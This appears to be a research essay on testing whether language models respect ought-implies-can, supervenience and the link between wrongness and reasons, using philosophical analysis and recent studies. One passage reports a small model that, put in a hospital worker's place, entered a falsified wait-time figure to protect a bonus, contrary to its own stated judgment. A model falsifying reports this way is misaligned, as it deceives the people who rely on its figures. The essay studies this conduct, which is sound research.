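# Whether Language Models Respect Conceptual Constraints on Moral Judgment

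## The question and the ideas it rests on

Language models such as Claude and ChatGPT answer moral questions every day, and researchers usually check the answers by comparing them with what people say. They could also check whether the answers respect certain connections between moral judgments. Some philosophers hold that anyone who has moral concepts must accept these connections, whatever else they believe about right and wrong. If a model's answers violated one, that would be some sign that the model produces words like "ought" and "wrong" without much understanding of what they mean. Few researchers have tested models for this directly, so much of the evidence has to come from related work.

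Such a test would use cases like this one from *Inability and Obligation in Moral Judgment* (Buckwalter and Turri, 2015). Walter promised to pick up Brown from the airport, but a serious car accident on the day of the flight leaves Walter physically unable to go. Buckwalter and Turri asked online participants whether Walter is still obligated to pick Brown up, and offered four answers, which paired "obligated" or "not obligated" with "able" or "not able". Most participants chose "obligated" and "not able", a combination that many philosophers think the idea of obligation rules out. Researchers can put the same question to a model without changing it.

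### Three constraints

The principle behind that thought is "ought implies can" (OIC), which means that a person ought to do something only if they can do it. Equivalently, if Walter cannot get to the airport, he has no obligation to pick Brown up. *Does ought imply can?* calls this logically equivalent form "Inability Eliminates Obligation". A model breaks OIC if it answers that Walter is obligated to pick Brown up and that he is unable to.

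Supervenience is the thesis that two cases alike in every descriptive respect must be alike morally. Descriptive respects are those we can state without moral words, such as who promised what, how bad the crash was, and whether anyone else could drive. If a second man's promise, crash, injuries and every other descriptive detail matched Walter's, a model that excused Walter and condemned the second man would violate supervenience.

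Another constraint is that if an act is wrong, there is some reason not to do it. Philosophers often mean a pro tanto reason, one that counts against the act but that other considerations can outweigh. If Walter had been in perfect health and had gone to the cinema instead, a model might well classify that as wrong. If its output also included the claim that nothing counted against his going, it would break the constraint.

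### Conceptual truths and moral opinions

"Bachelors are male" expresses a conceptual truth, since the meaning of the words is enough to make it true. "Lying is usually wrong" is a substantive moral claim, which a person can fully understand and still reject. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analytic/Synthetic Distinction* illustrates the contrast with pairs of sentences such as "If Holmes killed Sikes, then Sikes is dead" and "If Holmes killed Sikes, then Watson is dead". A competent speaker can accept the first just by understanding it, but needs information about Watson to accept the second.

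People can disagree substantively about something only if they share the concept of it, and someone who denies a conceptual truth may not share the concept. If a man introduces his sister as a bachelor, listeners will guess that he does not know the word, misspoke, or is joking. Hardly anyone will think he has an unusual view about bachelors. If he says that lying is usually fine, people will assume that he means what they mean by "lying" and "fine" and that he disagrees with them about morality. Testing models on "ought implies can" (OIC) rather than on a moral question such as euthanasia is attractive because the tester does not have to be right about the moral question.

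Breaching a conceptual connection is evidence of a poor grasp of the concept, but well short of proof. One of Kant's criteria for a conceptual truth was that it follows by the principle of contradiction alone. Jerrold Katz observed, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that this criterion admits every logical consequence of a definition, including many that nobody would say the concept contains. A person can surely master a concept and miss one of its remoter consequences. In 2007 the philosopher Timothy Williamson went further, arguing that a speaker may reject even an apparent triviality for theoretical reasons and still understand it. *Is Understanding Epistemic in Nature?* argues in reply that Williamson's arguments defeat only the most demanding accounts of understanding. A test of models probably needs only a milder account. If people who grasp a concept normally respect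 the connection, repeated breaches need an explanation, which could be poor grasp, misreading or noise.

Philosophers also dispute which claims are conceptual truths. In *The moral fixed points*, Cuneo and Shafer-Landau (2014) argue that many substantive moral propositions are. In a reply also titled *The Moral Fixed Points*, Ingram doubts that any are. OIC, supervenience and the link between wrongness and reasons look like better candidates, since they limit how judgments can fit together but leave open which acts are wrong. Moral functionalism, the view that ordinary moral beliefs and inferences give moral words their meaning, is one explanation of why they might be conceptual truths.

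It is also harder to infer understanding from a model's answers than from a person's. Teachers can infer understanding from a handful of exam answers because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) makes this precise by treating an interpretation of a concept as a function *f* that marks each relevant string of text as a valid use (1) or an invalid one (0), with *f\** as the correct interpretation. A "keystone" is a smallest set of questions such that any human who answers all of them correctly must have *f* = *f\**. This guarantee covers only human interpretations. If models can misread a concept in ways that no human would, a model can pass every keystone question and still have the concept wrong. Likewise, a wrong answer that would show confusion in a person may have a different source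 in a model.

### How a model arrives at a verdict

A language model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, which are words, parts of words, characters or numbers. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model generates text. Given a prompt, the model assigns every token a probability of coming next. A sampling rule then picks one token, a step that involves chance. The program adds the token to the text and repeats the process.

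A setting called temperature controls how strongly the program favors the more probable options when it picks one. Typically, the program raises each probability to the power 1/*T*, where *T* is the temperature, and rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose a model gives "obligated" 0.8 and "not obligated" 0.2 at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5 the split becomes about 0.94 to 0.06, and at temperature 2 about 0.67 to 0.33. Close to zero, the program returns "obligated" every time, even though the model gave the other answer a probability of 0.2. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) found in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* that temperature alone could move the rate of violations by AI agents by up to 48 percentage points.

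A model has a distribution of verdicts on Walter, and each reply is one draw from it. Its width depends on the model and the question. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) put 2,939 everyday conflicts to several models three times each. GPT-4.1 gave the same verdict all three times in 96.1% of them, and DeepSeek V3 in 86.6%. Answers varied more in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), a study of health-care decisions that used five- and seven-point scales. A model's most common answer there typically made up between 63% and 84% of ten runs, depending on the question. A hundred runs of one model are also not equivalent to a survey of a hundred people. *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026) makes this point after finding that a model at temperature 1 gave the same rating on every trial of one type. People vary because they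 read things differently, whereas repeated runs only sample one fixed distribution.

This can mislead anyone testing conceptual constraints. Sampling alone can lead a model to answer "obligated" once and "not obligated" once when asked about Walter twice in identical words. The two answers look like a clear breach of supervenience, because they are different moral verdicts on the same facts. A fair test therefore has to compare whole distributions of answers or look for a contradiction within a single reply.

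It also needs a rule for how strongly a model's answers must favor one option before that option counts as "the model's verdict". Wasson and colleagues tested whether five models' choices between pairs of moral violations fitted a single ranking of moral principles. When each choice had to follow the ranking with a probability of at least one half, 36 of 60 sets of choices fitted. When the required probability was raised to nine tenths, 8 of the 60 fitted.

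The format of the question also matters. In a forced choice, the model must choose from a given list, so a tester can read the probability of each option from the first token. Wasson and colleagues had models reply only "1" or "2" and divided each label's probability by the sum of the two. But a yes/no reply combines the verdict, the word that expresses it and that word's position among the options. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, varied these independently across twenty moral dilemmas and ten models. With reasoning switched off, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a bias of 0.70 towards the word "no" and 0.21 towards whichever option came last, on a scale where 1 is the largest possible bias. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna, also without reasoning, had almost no bias towards either word but a bias of 0.42 towards the affirmative verdict, whatever its label.

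Free text avoids much of this. Huang let models state a decision in their own words and had a second model record it. The models committed to one course of action in 97.5% of replies, and recorders from two model families agreed on 99.3% of the replies that both scored. For Walter, free text also allows an answer like "he was obligated until the crash, and now he owes Brown a phone call", which a yes/no question would not, though someone then has to decide how to score it.

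Many current models can also write out reasoning before they answer. The verdict then depends on which line of reasoning *r* the sampler happened to produce:

P(verdict) = Σ P(*r*) × P(verdict | *r*), summed over all possible lines of reasoning.

The first token no longer reveals this quantity, so the tester has to run the model many times and count its verdicts. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, tested five models on 100 scenarios with reasoning switched on and off. The majority verdict changed in 1% to 9% of scenarios, depending on the model, though with three samples per scenario some of those changes may be noise. The models also differed in how much they reasoned. Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose verdict changed in 1% of scenarios, used 33 reasoning tokens on average, while Qwen3.5, whose verdict changed in 9%, used 2,639. In all five models, the ethical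 theory given as the basis for the verdict changed more often than the verdict did.

### Endorsing, judging and acting

A model could respect OIC in three ways. It could endorse the principle when asked whether people are ever obligated to do what they cannot. It could apply the principle in its judgments, by denying that the injured Walter is obligated. Or it could apply the principle in its actions, for example by not logging a breach of duty against Walter when it runs the rota for a firm of drivers. A model that does one of these may not do the others.

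A model can endorse a principle just by repeating it. The slogan "ought implies can" appears all over the philosophical writing that models learn from, whereas a verdict on Walter requires the model to notice that the slogan bears on a car crash. Outside morality, the gap between stating an idea and applying it can be large. Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. When a model had defined a concept correctly, it still failed about 40% of the tasks that asked it to produce or edit an example, and it misclassified roughly 28% of examples, where guessing would misclassify half. Those models date from 2024 and 2025. More recently, *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) found that a Llama model recognised what characters in a story knew or believed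 99.4% of the time but applied this correctly only 27.5% of the time. On two other benchmarks the gap was much smaller, and for one model it reversed, so no single figure for the gap holds in general.

The nearest measurement on moral matters concerns values. *Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) compared the values that ten models endorsed on a questionnaire with the values behind their choices in 3,000 real-life situations. The average correlation was 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for 47 people, so the models' figure is not good evidence that they lack the relevant concepts. Values are also looser than principles, since a person can value security and still sometimes take a risk without contradicting herself.

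The opposite mismatch is also possible. A model might correctly answer that philosophers disagree about OIC and still follow it in every case it is given, just as speakers follow rules of grammar that they could not state.

Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, distinguish the ability to understand moral concepts from the ability to act on that understanding. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Principled Under Pressure*, measured how far a model's actions depart from its judgments by posing each scenario twice, first about a third person and then with the model in that person's place. In one scenario, Dana works in a hospital office where the average emergency wait is 38 minutes, and a bonus that pays for her job depends on a figure below 30. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, a small open model, judged that Dana should report 38. When put in Dana's place, it entered 29 in 20 of 32 runs.

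Reblitz-Richardson kept scenarios partly because the model's behaviour in them was mixed. Under pressure, the model mostly took the action it had judged wrong in 19% of cases. Without pressure, the figure was still 10%, partly because the model reasoned before judging but acted immediately. The uncertainty range for the difference reaches zero, although a finer measure based on probabilities shows a small excess under pressure. Three other models showed no detectable gap. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that the gap widens sharply once models work as autonomous agents. That conclusion rests on stress tests with conflicting goals or social pressure. The controlled comparison suggests a more modest effect that varies from model to model, though it tested small models with fixed menus of actions.

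Action is the least direct evidence about concepts. A person who does what she believes is wrong must have the concept of wrongness to believe that. Good conduct can also result merely from how a system is set up, since a rota program with no button for logging breaches will never log one against Walter. Verdicts on cases are more direct evidence, and researchers have mostly collected those. Snoswell and colleagues surveyed 69 papers on models' ethical competence, and all but one tested verdicts.

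## Which constraints to test, and why they might be conceptual

Testers have to choose which connections a model's verdicts should respect before they can count breaches. They also need some reason to think these connections come from the meanings of moral words, because otherwise a breach might just reflect an unusual moral opinion. Moral functionalism is an attempt to supply that reason. Critics have found problems with it, and some of those problems affect which connections are worth testing.

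### How moral functionalism defines "right"

Moral functionalism is modeled on a view about words for mental states. On that view, "pain" means whatever state plays the pain role in our everyday theory of the mind, for instance by resulting from injury and making people wince. In *Moral Functionalism*, Jackson and Pettit extend this view to moral words. They hold that an act is right if and only if it has the property that plays the rightness role in folk morality, the body of ordinary beliefs and inferences about right and wrong.

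Jackson and Pettit sort the contents of folk morality into three kinds of clause. Input clauses lead from nonmoral descriptions to moral ones, as in "killing is typically wrong". Internal role clauses connect moral descriptions with each other, as in the claim that an agent ought to do whichever available option is morally best. Output clauses connect moral beliefs with conduct, as in the claim that people who believe they ought to stop eating meat tend to become vegetarians. They expect readers to dispute the examples. Someone who thinks that morality does not always demand the best will reject their internal role clause, but will probably accept the weaker claim that doing what is best is always permissible.

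Jackson and Pettit's main argument comes from the way philosophers argue about ethical theories. Critics of utilitarianism, the theory that we ought always to do whatever has the best results overall, complain that it sometimes approves of punishing the innocent, that it asks too much, and that nobody could live by it. The first complaint concerns input clauses, the second internal role clauses, and the third output clauses. Jackson and Pettit think that if utilitarians could answer all these complaints, there would be nothing left to argue about. That would make sense if the clauses fix what the moral words mean.

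Jackson and Pettit turn the clauses into a definition by first joining them into one long sentence, T(M₁, …, Mₙ), where M₁ to Mₙ are all the moral terms in it. For example, a folk morality with only two moral terms might read: "Killing is typically wrong, whatever is wrong ought not to be done, and people who believe that something ought not to be done tend not to do it."

The next step is to replace each moral term with a variable and claim that some properties fit the result. The miniature version becomes: "There are properties x₁ and x₂ such that killing typically has x₁, whatever has x₁ has x₂, and people who believe that something has x₂ tend not to do it." Philosophers call this a Ramsey sentence, after Frank Ramsey. For the whole of folk morality it is

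(∃x₁) … (∃xₙ) T(x₁, …, xₙ),

where "(∃x₁)" means "there is a property x₁ such that". The definition of "right" then follows:

*y* is right if and only if (∃x₁) … (∃xₙ) [*y* has xᵢ and T(x₁, …, xₙ)],

where xᵢ is the variable that took the place of "rightness". In words, to be right is to have the property that fills the rightness place in folk morality. Everything after "if and only if" is free of moral terms, so the definition is not circular, even though folk morality explains moral terms partly by their links to each other.

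"Dangerous" and "risky" satisfy the miniature version as well as "wrong" and "ought not to be done" do, since killing is typically dangerous, whatever is dangerous is risky, and people tend to avoid what they believe is risky. The full folk morality would rule that pair out. But van Roojen (1995), reviewing an earlier paper by Jackson and Pettit, wondered whether even the full theory would single out one set of properties. If several sets fitted equally well, the clauses would not determine what "right" refers to.

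### Learning the clauses

Jackson and Pettit think that people learn moral words by mastering the clauses. Parents point out examples of good and bad behaviour, teach children how to reason with moral labels, and make clear what conduct a judgment calls for. Intending to mean what other people mean is not enough. Someone with only a rough idea of what a TKO is may accept that John Doe lost on one, but Jackson and Pettit think that person does not yet mean by "TKO" what boxing fans mean. A language model that had learned only which sentences tend to contain "ought" might be in a similar position.

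Jackson and Pettit also allow, as van Roojen explains, that people can hold a moral belief in either of two ways. The intellectual way requires having every concept in the analysis and explicitly assenting to the belief. The other is to be disposed to make the inferences that the analysis supports, such as treating similar cases as morally similar. This is close to the difference between endorsing OIC and applying it to Walter, which suggests that a tester should not require a model to do both. However, the dispositions Jackson and Pettit describe include wanting to do what is right, and it is much less clear how to test a language model for that.

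### Where the three constraints fit

Jackson and Pettit discuss supervenience at some length, but they do not list OIC or the link from wrongness to reasons among their clauses. We therefore have to infer where those two belong.

Supervenience follows from the form of the definition and is not itself a clause of folk morality. Suppose Walter's failure to reach the airport and another man's failure are alike in every respect we can state without moral words. The definition of the wrongness place in folk morality contains no moral words, so the two failures are alike in whether they have the property that fills that place. Either both are wrong or neither is. This argument works whatever clauses folk morality contains. Two communities with very different moral beliefs would both have to respect supervenience, and an unfamiliar moral outlook would not excuse a model's violation of it.

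OIC could be an input clause, since it leads from a nonmoral description to a moral one when stated as "if a person cannot do something, it is not the case that they ought to do it". It also follows from the clause Jackson and Pettit give as their example of an internal role. If the best option available to Walter settles what he ought to do, then what he ought to do is among his available options, so presumably he can do it.

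Even the weaker clause, that doing what is best is always permissible, leads to OIC if we add that it is impermissible to do anything that excludes what one is obligated to do. Suppose the best thing Walter can do from his hospital bed is to phone Brown. Phoning is then permissible. But phoning, like everything else Walter can do, involves not picking Brown up, so it would be impermissible if he were still obligated to pick Brown up. He is therefore not obligated to do so. People can reject the first premise by saying that Walter is in a dilemma where every option is wrong, or the second by saying that some breaches of obligation are permissible. If a model answers that Walter is still obligated, a tester could find out which premise its answers conflict with by asking whether he does anything impermissible by staying in bed and phoning.

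In folk morality, ability might also be a condition on blame. Elliott and Isserow, in *Moral Kombat*, give the example that if giving to charity is obligatory, then a morally responsible person who *can* give and does not has done something blameworthy. A community could require ability for blame but not for obligation, and its members would then say that Walter has an obligation he can't meet and is blameless for not meeting it.

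The link between wrongness and reasons, "if an act is wrong, there is some reason not to do it", is an internal role clause if "reason" is itself a moral term. Otherwise, we can restate it as an input clause, "if there is no reason against an act, it is not wrong". Van Roojen asked whether "reason", "rational" and similar words are moral terms, and saw a difficulty either way. If they are among the terms that folk morality defines, there are more variables to fill and probably more ways to fill them. If they are not, it is unclear whether the analysis has reduced the evaluative to the natural. The question has some bearing on testing, because a model that misused "wrong" and "reason" in matching ways could respect the link without understanding either word. A test of the link therefore needs some check on how the model uses "reason" elsewhere.

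### How much of the network a speaker can reject

Jackson and Pettit do not expect anyone to accept all of folk morality, because some of its attitudes should probably be abandoned and parts of it are inconsistent. For example, people's immediate reactions to different versions of the trolley problem, in which saving several people from a runaway trolley means that one other person dies, often conflict. Jackson and Pettit therefore prefer to define moral terms by their places in *mature* folk morality, the theory that people would converge on after enough debate and reflection. Someone who rejects a clause of folk morality today may be rejecting one that mature folk morality would also leave out.

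They are also willing to relax a clause if nothing in the world quite fits it. People once thought that being impossible to split was part of the meaning of "atom". After physicists split atoms, the sensible response was to drop that clause and go on believing in atoms. Elliott and Isserow similarly say that "obligatory" refers to the "best deserver" of the obligation role, which is whatever plays that role or, failing that, whatever comes closest, provided it comes close enough. A person can therefore disagree with parts of folk morality and still think moral thoughts.

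Critics object that "impermissible" keeps its meaning throughout an argument about which killings are impermissible, so the clauses people argue over cannot give it that meaning. Jackson and Pettit deny that meanings and verdicts are so independent. On their view, two people can disagree about which substances are poisonous only if they agree on what it takes to be poisonous. But they do not say how many of the moral clauses two people must share, and it is hard to see how anyone could.

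They also consider that people may never converge. In what they call the more pessimistic reply, reflection leaves several consistent moral theories whose clauses are similar but not identical. Moral words would then mean slightly different things to different groups. The groups could still disagree substantively about many issues, but some of their disputes would be merely verbal.

Robinson, in *Moral Functionalism, Ethical Quasi-Relativism, and the Canberra Plan*, argues that this has worse consequences than it seems to. If what people mean now depends on which group they would end up in, nobody knows which of today's moral disputes are genuine, because nobody knows who would end up where. If it doesn't, mature folk morality cannot explain what they mean now. The difficulty looks worse for a language model, which learned its moral words from the writing of people who might well have ended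 up in different groups.

So one broken platitude need not show that a model lacks the concept. Imagine a model that reliably answers that Walter is still obligated to pick Brown up. It also answers that he is not to blame, that he should phone if he can, and that a healthy man who skipped the trip to see a film would have acted wrongly. Obligation surely still best fits the role that this model gives to "obligated". On the pessimistic reply, the model might be using a neighbouring moral vocabulary, perhaps the same one as most of Buckwalter and Turri's participants. The model's answers would suggest that it lacked the concept only if they broke several platitudes at once. The exception is supervenience, where a single violation could suggest this, because supervenience holds in every neighbouring vocabulary.

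### Göring and Moral Twin Earth

In *Against analytic moral functionalism* (2000), Nick Zangwill objects to the input clauses, arguing that Jackson and Pettit's examples are substantive moral claims and cannot plausibly be true by meaning alone. For instance, the claim that all human beings have equal moral standing is substantive. Hermann Göring rejected it and was loyal only to some of humankind, but Zangwill thinks he was not conceptually confused.

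A functionalist can answer that Göring accepted enough of the other clauses to share our concepts. This is probably right, but it gives testers no reason to use the clause he rejected. If someone can deny that human beings have equal standing and still know what "wrong" means, a model's denial would be morally alarming but would be weak evidence about its concepts.

Zangwill does not object to every constraint on moral judgment. In *Moral Dependence and Natural Properties*, he explores what he calls the Because Constraint, under which anyone who judges an act bad should think some nonmoral property makes it bad. If Caligula acted badly, something made his act bad, perhaps his pleasure in causing pain for its own sake. Göring could have satisfied this constraint without changing any of his loyalties.

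Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons use a thought experiment, Moral Twin Earth, to argue against functionalism, the view that a community's moral theory fixes what its moral words mean. In Elliott and Isserow's version, Sonya comes from a world like ours and Kano from a near-copy of it. Both peoples use "right" and "obligatory" to reason about well-being, tend to act on these judgments, and treat them as especially important. But Sonya's folk morality is broadly about producing good results, while Kano's puts more weight on duties that hold regardless of results. Sonya says that giving to charity is obligatory, and Kano says that it is not. If each folk morality defines its own word "obligatory", both can be speaking truly and there is no disagreement between them, yet most people feel that there is. Horgan and Timmons conclude that the words mean the same in both worlds, so functionalism is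 false. They also call it chauvinistic, because it implies that anyone with a different folk morality lacks our moral concepts.

According to *Biting the Bullet on Moral Twin Earth* (2014), some critics accept that there is no real disagreement. Elliott and Isserow reply that the words may differ in meaning, but the two speakers still disagree in what they believe. Sonya thinks that there are usually especially weighty reasons, apart from self-interest, to give to charity, and Kano thinks that there are not. This disagreement is real whatever either of them means by "obligatory". To illustrate a merely verbal dispute, Elliott and Isserow imagine a people who apply "right" only to vigorous exercise and "permissible" to going to the gym, in which case we would conclude that they were talking about fitness.

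Elliott and Isserow's reply seems to work, but it relies on both speakers connecting obligation with reasons. If Kano's "obligatory" implied nothing about what anyone had reason to do, little would distinguish him from the people at the gym. This is a good argument for testing whether models link wrongness to reasons. The story also favours testing constraints that largely leave open which acts are right, since Sonya and Kano could both accept supervenience, OIC and the link to reasons despite their different theories of right and wrong.

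### Moral fixed points

Cuneo and Shafer-Landau take nearly the opposite approach. They reject the functionalist attempt to reduce moral concepts to nonmoral ones, and they give ten examples of "moral fixed points", the particular moral claims they regard as conceptual truths. One is that it is wrong to slaughter a fellow person for recreation, and another is that there is some moral reason to help people in distress when helping is very easy and inexpensive. The claims of wrongness are pro tanto, and all ten apply only to beings like us in worlds like ours, because they might not hold in a world where, say, people who are killed soon regenerate. OIC is not on the list, though they don't claim the list is complete.

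They hold that the concept "wrong" applies to recreational slaughter by its very essence. They offer four signs that a claim is a conceptual truth. It is necessarily true if it is true at all, people can know it just by understanding the concepts in it, and denying it bewilders people who have those concepts. It also helps to define the subject, so anyone who rejects it seems to be talking about something else. In their view, someone who rejects a few fixed points is, to that extent, an incompetent moral thinker, and someone who rejects many is not thinking about morality at all. Like Jackson and Pettit, they do not say where the threshold lies.

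On Cuneo and Shafer-Landau's view, moral error theorists, who hold that nothing is right or wrong, have a defective grasp of moral concepts because they deny that recreational slaughter is wrong. This includes error theorists who have written books on the subject. Evers and Streumer (2016), in *Are the Moral Fixed Points Conceptual Truths?*, compare the fixed points to a Christian's belief that God rewards benevolence. Perhaps a faith must include that belief to count as Christianity, but it cannot be a conceptual truth that God rewards benevolence, because it is not a conceptual truth that God exists. At most, it is conceptually true that *if* God rewards anything, God rewards benevolence. Likewise, it is at most conceptually true that *if* anything is wrong, recreational slaughter is wrong, and an error theorist can accept that.

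Cuneo and Shafer-Landau could reply that wrongness is unlike God because, once a slaughter has taken place, nothing else has to exist for it to be wrong. Evers and Streumer answer with an "anti-moralist", whose concept "wrong-anti" guides conduct and blame just as "wrong" does for us. The anti-moralist regards it as a conceptual truth that *stopping* recreational slaughter is wrong-anti. If a concept and ordinary facts for it to apply to were enough, the anti-moralist's claim would be as secure as ours. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants the fixed points to describe a real moral order.

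All three constraints avoid this objection, because none of them implies that anything is wrong or that anyone has an obligation. Error theorists can accept that a person ought to do something only if they can do it, that wrong acts have reasons against them, and that cases alike in every descriptive respect are alike morally. A model that consistently produced denials that anything is right or wrong would not violate any of the three.

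### What makes a constraint worth testing

A constraint worth testing should be widely accepted, contain little moral opinion, and have a clear breach condition.

If competent speakers often reject a connection, a model that rejects it may just be reproducing their usage. Speakers are least likely to reject supervenience. Jackson and Pettit remark that it is rare to meet anyone who denies it, although philosophers dispute its exact form. Speakers also seem fairly unlikely to reject the link between wrongness and reasons. Elliott and Isserow expect most people to believe that moral obligations usually bring especially weighty reasons, and the constraint requires only that there be *some* reason against a wrong act.

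OIC is the doubtful case, because most people in the airport study described Walter as obligated and unable, apparently without the bewilderment that Cuneo and Shafer-Landau would expect. Robinson warns that people recite some truisms but hardly use them when applying the relevant words, and OIC might be one of these. He also quotes Jackson's view that the principles of folk morality are the ones people appeal to when settling moral arguments. Saying "But he couldn't get there" does end many complaints, though it may remove only the blame and not the obligation. Anyone who tests a model on OIC should therefore ask people the same questions and compare the answers.

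The constraints we test should depend on little moral opinion. This rules out the equal standing of human beings, as Göring's case shows. It also rules out the claim that we ought always to do what is best, since a model that rejected it would only be agreeing with utilitarianism's critics. The fixed points are unsuitable for the further reason that any widely used model will almost certainly condemn recreational slaughter, and could do so having learned only which acts people condemn.

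A constraint has a clear breach condition only if testers can say in advance which answers would break it. Many of the functionalist's clauses are too hedged to meet this requirement. For example, "Killing is typically wrong" is compatible with any verdict on any single killing. In *A Critique of A Priori Moral Knowledge*, Lane (2018) makes the related argument that some core moral claims of moral functionalism and similar theories either cannot be known without empirical evidence or are too indeterminate to serve the theories' purpose. Output clauses raise a different difficulty, since a model that judges meat-eating wrong does not eat and so cannot change its diet in response.

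The three constraints do much better, at least in principle, because testers can write down in advance which combinations of answers would break them. For OIC, both answers must concern the same time, since Walter may have been obligated before the crash but not after it. However, a model that never calls anything wrong or obligatory will pass all three tests without showing any grasp of the concepts. Testers should therefore report how often a model gave a verdict that could have led to a breach, as well as how often a breach occurred.

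## Turning a principle into test questions

Philosophers disagree about what each word in "ought implies can" means. The same answer about Walter can violate one version of the principle and satisfy another, so a tester has to choose a version before writing any questions.

### Which "ought"

Bradley (2024) argues in *Ought-Implies-Can in Context* that people use "ought" for at least three purposes: to express an ideal, to guide a decision, and to praise or blame. In Bradley's example, a student went to the movies instead of writing a paper due at 9 a.m. At 8:57 the professor, who knows all this, says the student ought to hand in the paper by nine. This is true as a statement of the ideal and fair as blame, but useless as guidance. If the student had spent the past month in a coma, the professor could still state the ideal but could not reasonably blame the student.

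Bradley explains the difference with possible worlds, which are complete ways things could go. "The student ought to hand in the paper" means that the student does so in the best of the worlds under consideration. People talking about ideals consider worlds out of the student's reach, but when they deliberate, they consider only worlds the student can bring about, so the student can do whatever the student ought to do. Bradley concludes that OIC is false for the ideal "ought", true for the deliberative one, and true for the "ought" of blame unless the person is to blame for being unable.

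Mizrahi quotes Wedgwood's claim that every kind of "ought" implies some kind of "can", so perhaps even an "ought" that expresses an ideal implies a weak kind. Either way, "Ought Walter to pick Brown up?" is a poor test question, because a "yes" might mean only that it would be best if he did.

"Obligated" is probably a safer word than "ought". King, in *‘Ought Implies Can’*, gives the example "There ought to be world peace", which makes sense but doesn't suggest that anyone is obligated to bring peace about. "Must" is stronger than "ought". Kürthy, Del Prete and Barlassina (2022), in *“Must” implies “can”*, point out that a sign can say that customers ought to wash their hands and employees must. They argue that "must" implies "can" and take no position on "ought". A tester could therefore ask about Walter using each of the three words and report the results separately.

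### Which "can", and when

"Can" is at least as ambiguous. Suppose a violinist has promised to play at a charity concert, and an enemy ties him to a chair. He still has the ability to play the violin, as Kürthy and colleagues note, but he can't play tonight. *I Ought, Therefore I Can* (Vranas, 2007) defines "can" as ability plus opportunity. Ability covers skill, physical capacity and knowledge, but not willingness. Someone who cannot bring herself to reach into a cesspool for her wallet can still do it in Vranas's sense. In everyday English, "can't" may also mean "isn't allowed to". If a doctor has forbidden Walter to leave the hospital, a model could answer that he can't leave even though he is able to walk out.

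Van Berkel and Lyon (2020), in *The Varieties of Ought-implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic*, collect ten versions of OIC from the philosophical literature and write each as a formula. STIT is short for "seeing to it that", and STIT logic describes what agents can bring about by their choices. The formulas use these symbols:

- ⊗ᵢφ: it ought to be the case for agent *i* that φ, where φ is some state of affairs
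- [*i*]φ: agent *i* sees to it that φ, by making a choice that guarantees it
- ◇φ: φ can still come true, given how things stand now
- ¬, ∧ and →: "not", "and" and "if … then"

Let *i* be Walter, and let φ be "Brown gets home from the airport". Six of the ten versions then come out as follows.

| "Ought" implies | Formula | What follows if it ought to be the case for Walter that Brown gets home |
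|---|---|---|
| Logical possibility | ⊗ᵢφ → ¬⊗ᵢ¬φ | It is not also the case that Brown ought, for Walter, to be stranded |
| Actual possibility | ⊗ᵢφ → ◇φ | Brown can still get home somehow |
| Ability | ⊗ᵢφ → ◇[*i*]φ | Walter has a choice that would guarantee it |
| Ability and opportunity | ⊗ᵢφ → (◇[*i*]φ ∧ ◇φ ∧ ◇¬φ) | Walter has such a choice, and Brown could also end up stranded |
| Control | ⊗ᵢφ → (◇[*i*]φ ∧ ◇[*i*]¬φ) | Walter has a choice that would guarantee it and another that would prevent it |
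| Normative ability | ⊗ᵢφ → ⊗ᵢ◇[*i*]φ | It ought to be the case that Walter has such a choice |

Logical possibility amounts to a kind of permission, since an act is permissible if there is no obligation to refrain from it. Philosophers who believe in moral dilemmas reject even this version, because they think a person can have conflicting obligations.

After the crash, Walter has no choice that would get Brown home, but Brown could take a taxi. A model that answers "obligated but unable" therefore violates the ability version but satisfies actual possibility. It may also satisfy normative ability, because we can say Walter ought to have been in a position to go. Control looks too strong, since even a healthy Walter could not stop Brown from taking a taxi. Van Berkel and Lyon suspect this too, and their final system restricts control to obligations the agent is able to violate.

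Some versions of "ought implies can" entail others. Anyone who accepts the ability version must also accept the actual-possibility and logical-possibility versions, but the normative-ability version is independent of all three. A tester who wants a violation that few philosophers would defend should therefore describe a duty that nobody could carry out. For example, if Brown's plane has turned back, nobody can meet him at the airport at noon. An answer that Walter is still obligated to meet him then violates both the ability and actual-possibility versions.

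Some duties do not fit the standard formulas. Vranas points out in *I Ought, Therefore I Can Obey* (2018) that if you have to vaccinate someone tomorrow only if you synthesize a vaccine today, the usual principles imply nothing useful about what you can do. Shared duties cause a different problem. Vranas (2024) imagines runners who have each promised to finish first in the same race. Each of them can do so, but they can all do so only by tying, which they may be unable to coordinate. A vignette should probably stick to one person with one unconditional duty.

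It should also fix the time. Streumer (2018), in *I Ought to Reply, So I Can*, writes times into the principle itself:

It can be true at *t*₁ that a person ought to perform an action at *t*₂ only if, at *t*₁, the person can perform it at *t*₂.

Streumer applies this to a vignette from earlier experiments. Adams has promised to meet Brown for lunch at noon at a place half an hour's drive away, but he decides he doesn't want to go and is still at home at 11:45. Under the timed principle, his obligation to be there at noon ended at 11:30. If the question leaves out the time, a model can answer "he ought to" as of 11:00 and "he can't" as of 11:45 without violating the principle.

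Streumer adds that even after 11:30, it is still true that Adams ought not to have made himself unable to come, and that he is to blame for missing lunch. These claims would make good answer options, because without them a model may be able to criticize Adams only by choosing "he ought to meet Brown."

### What kind of link "implies" is

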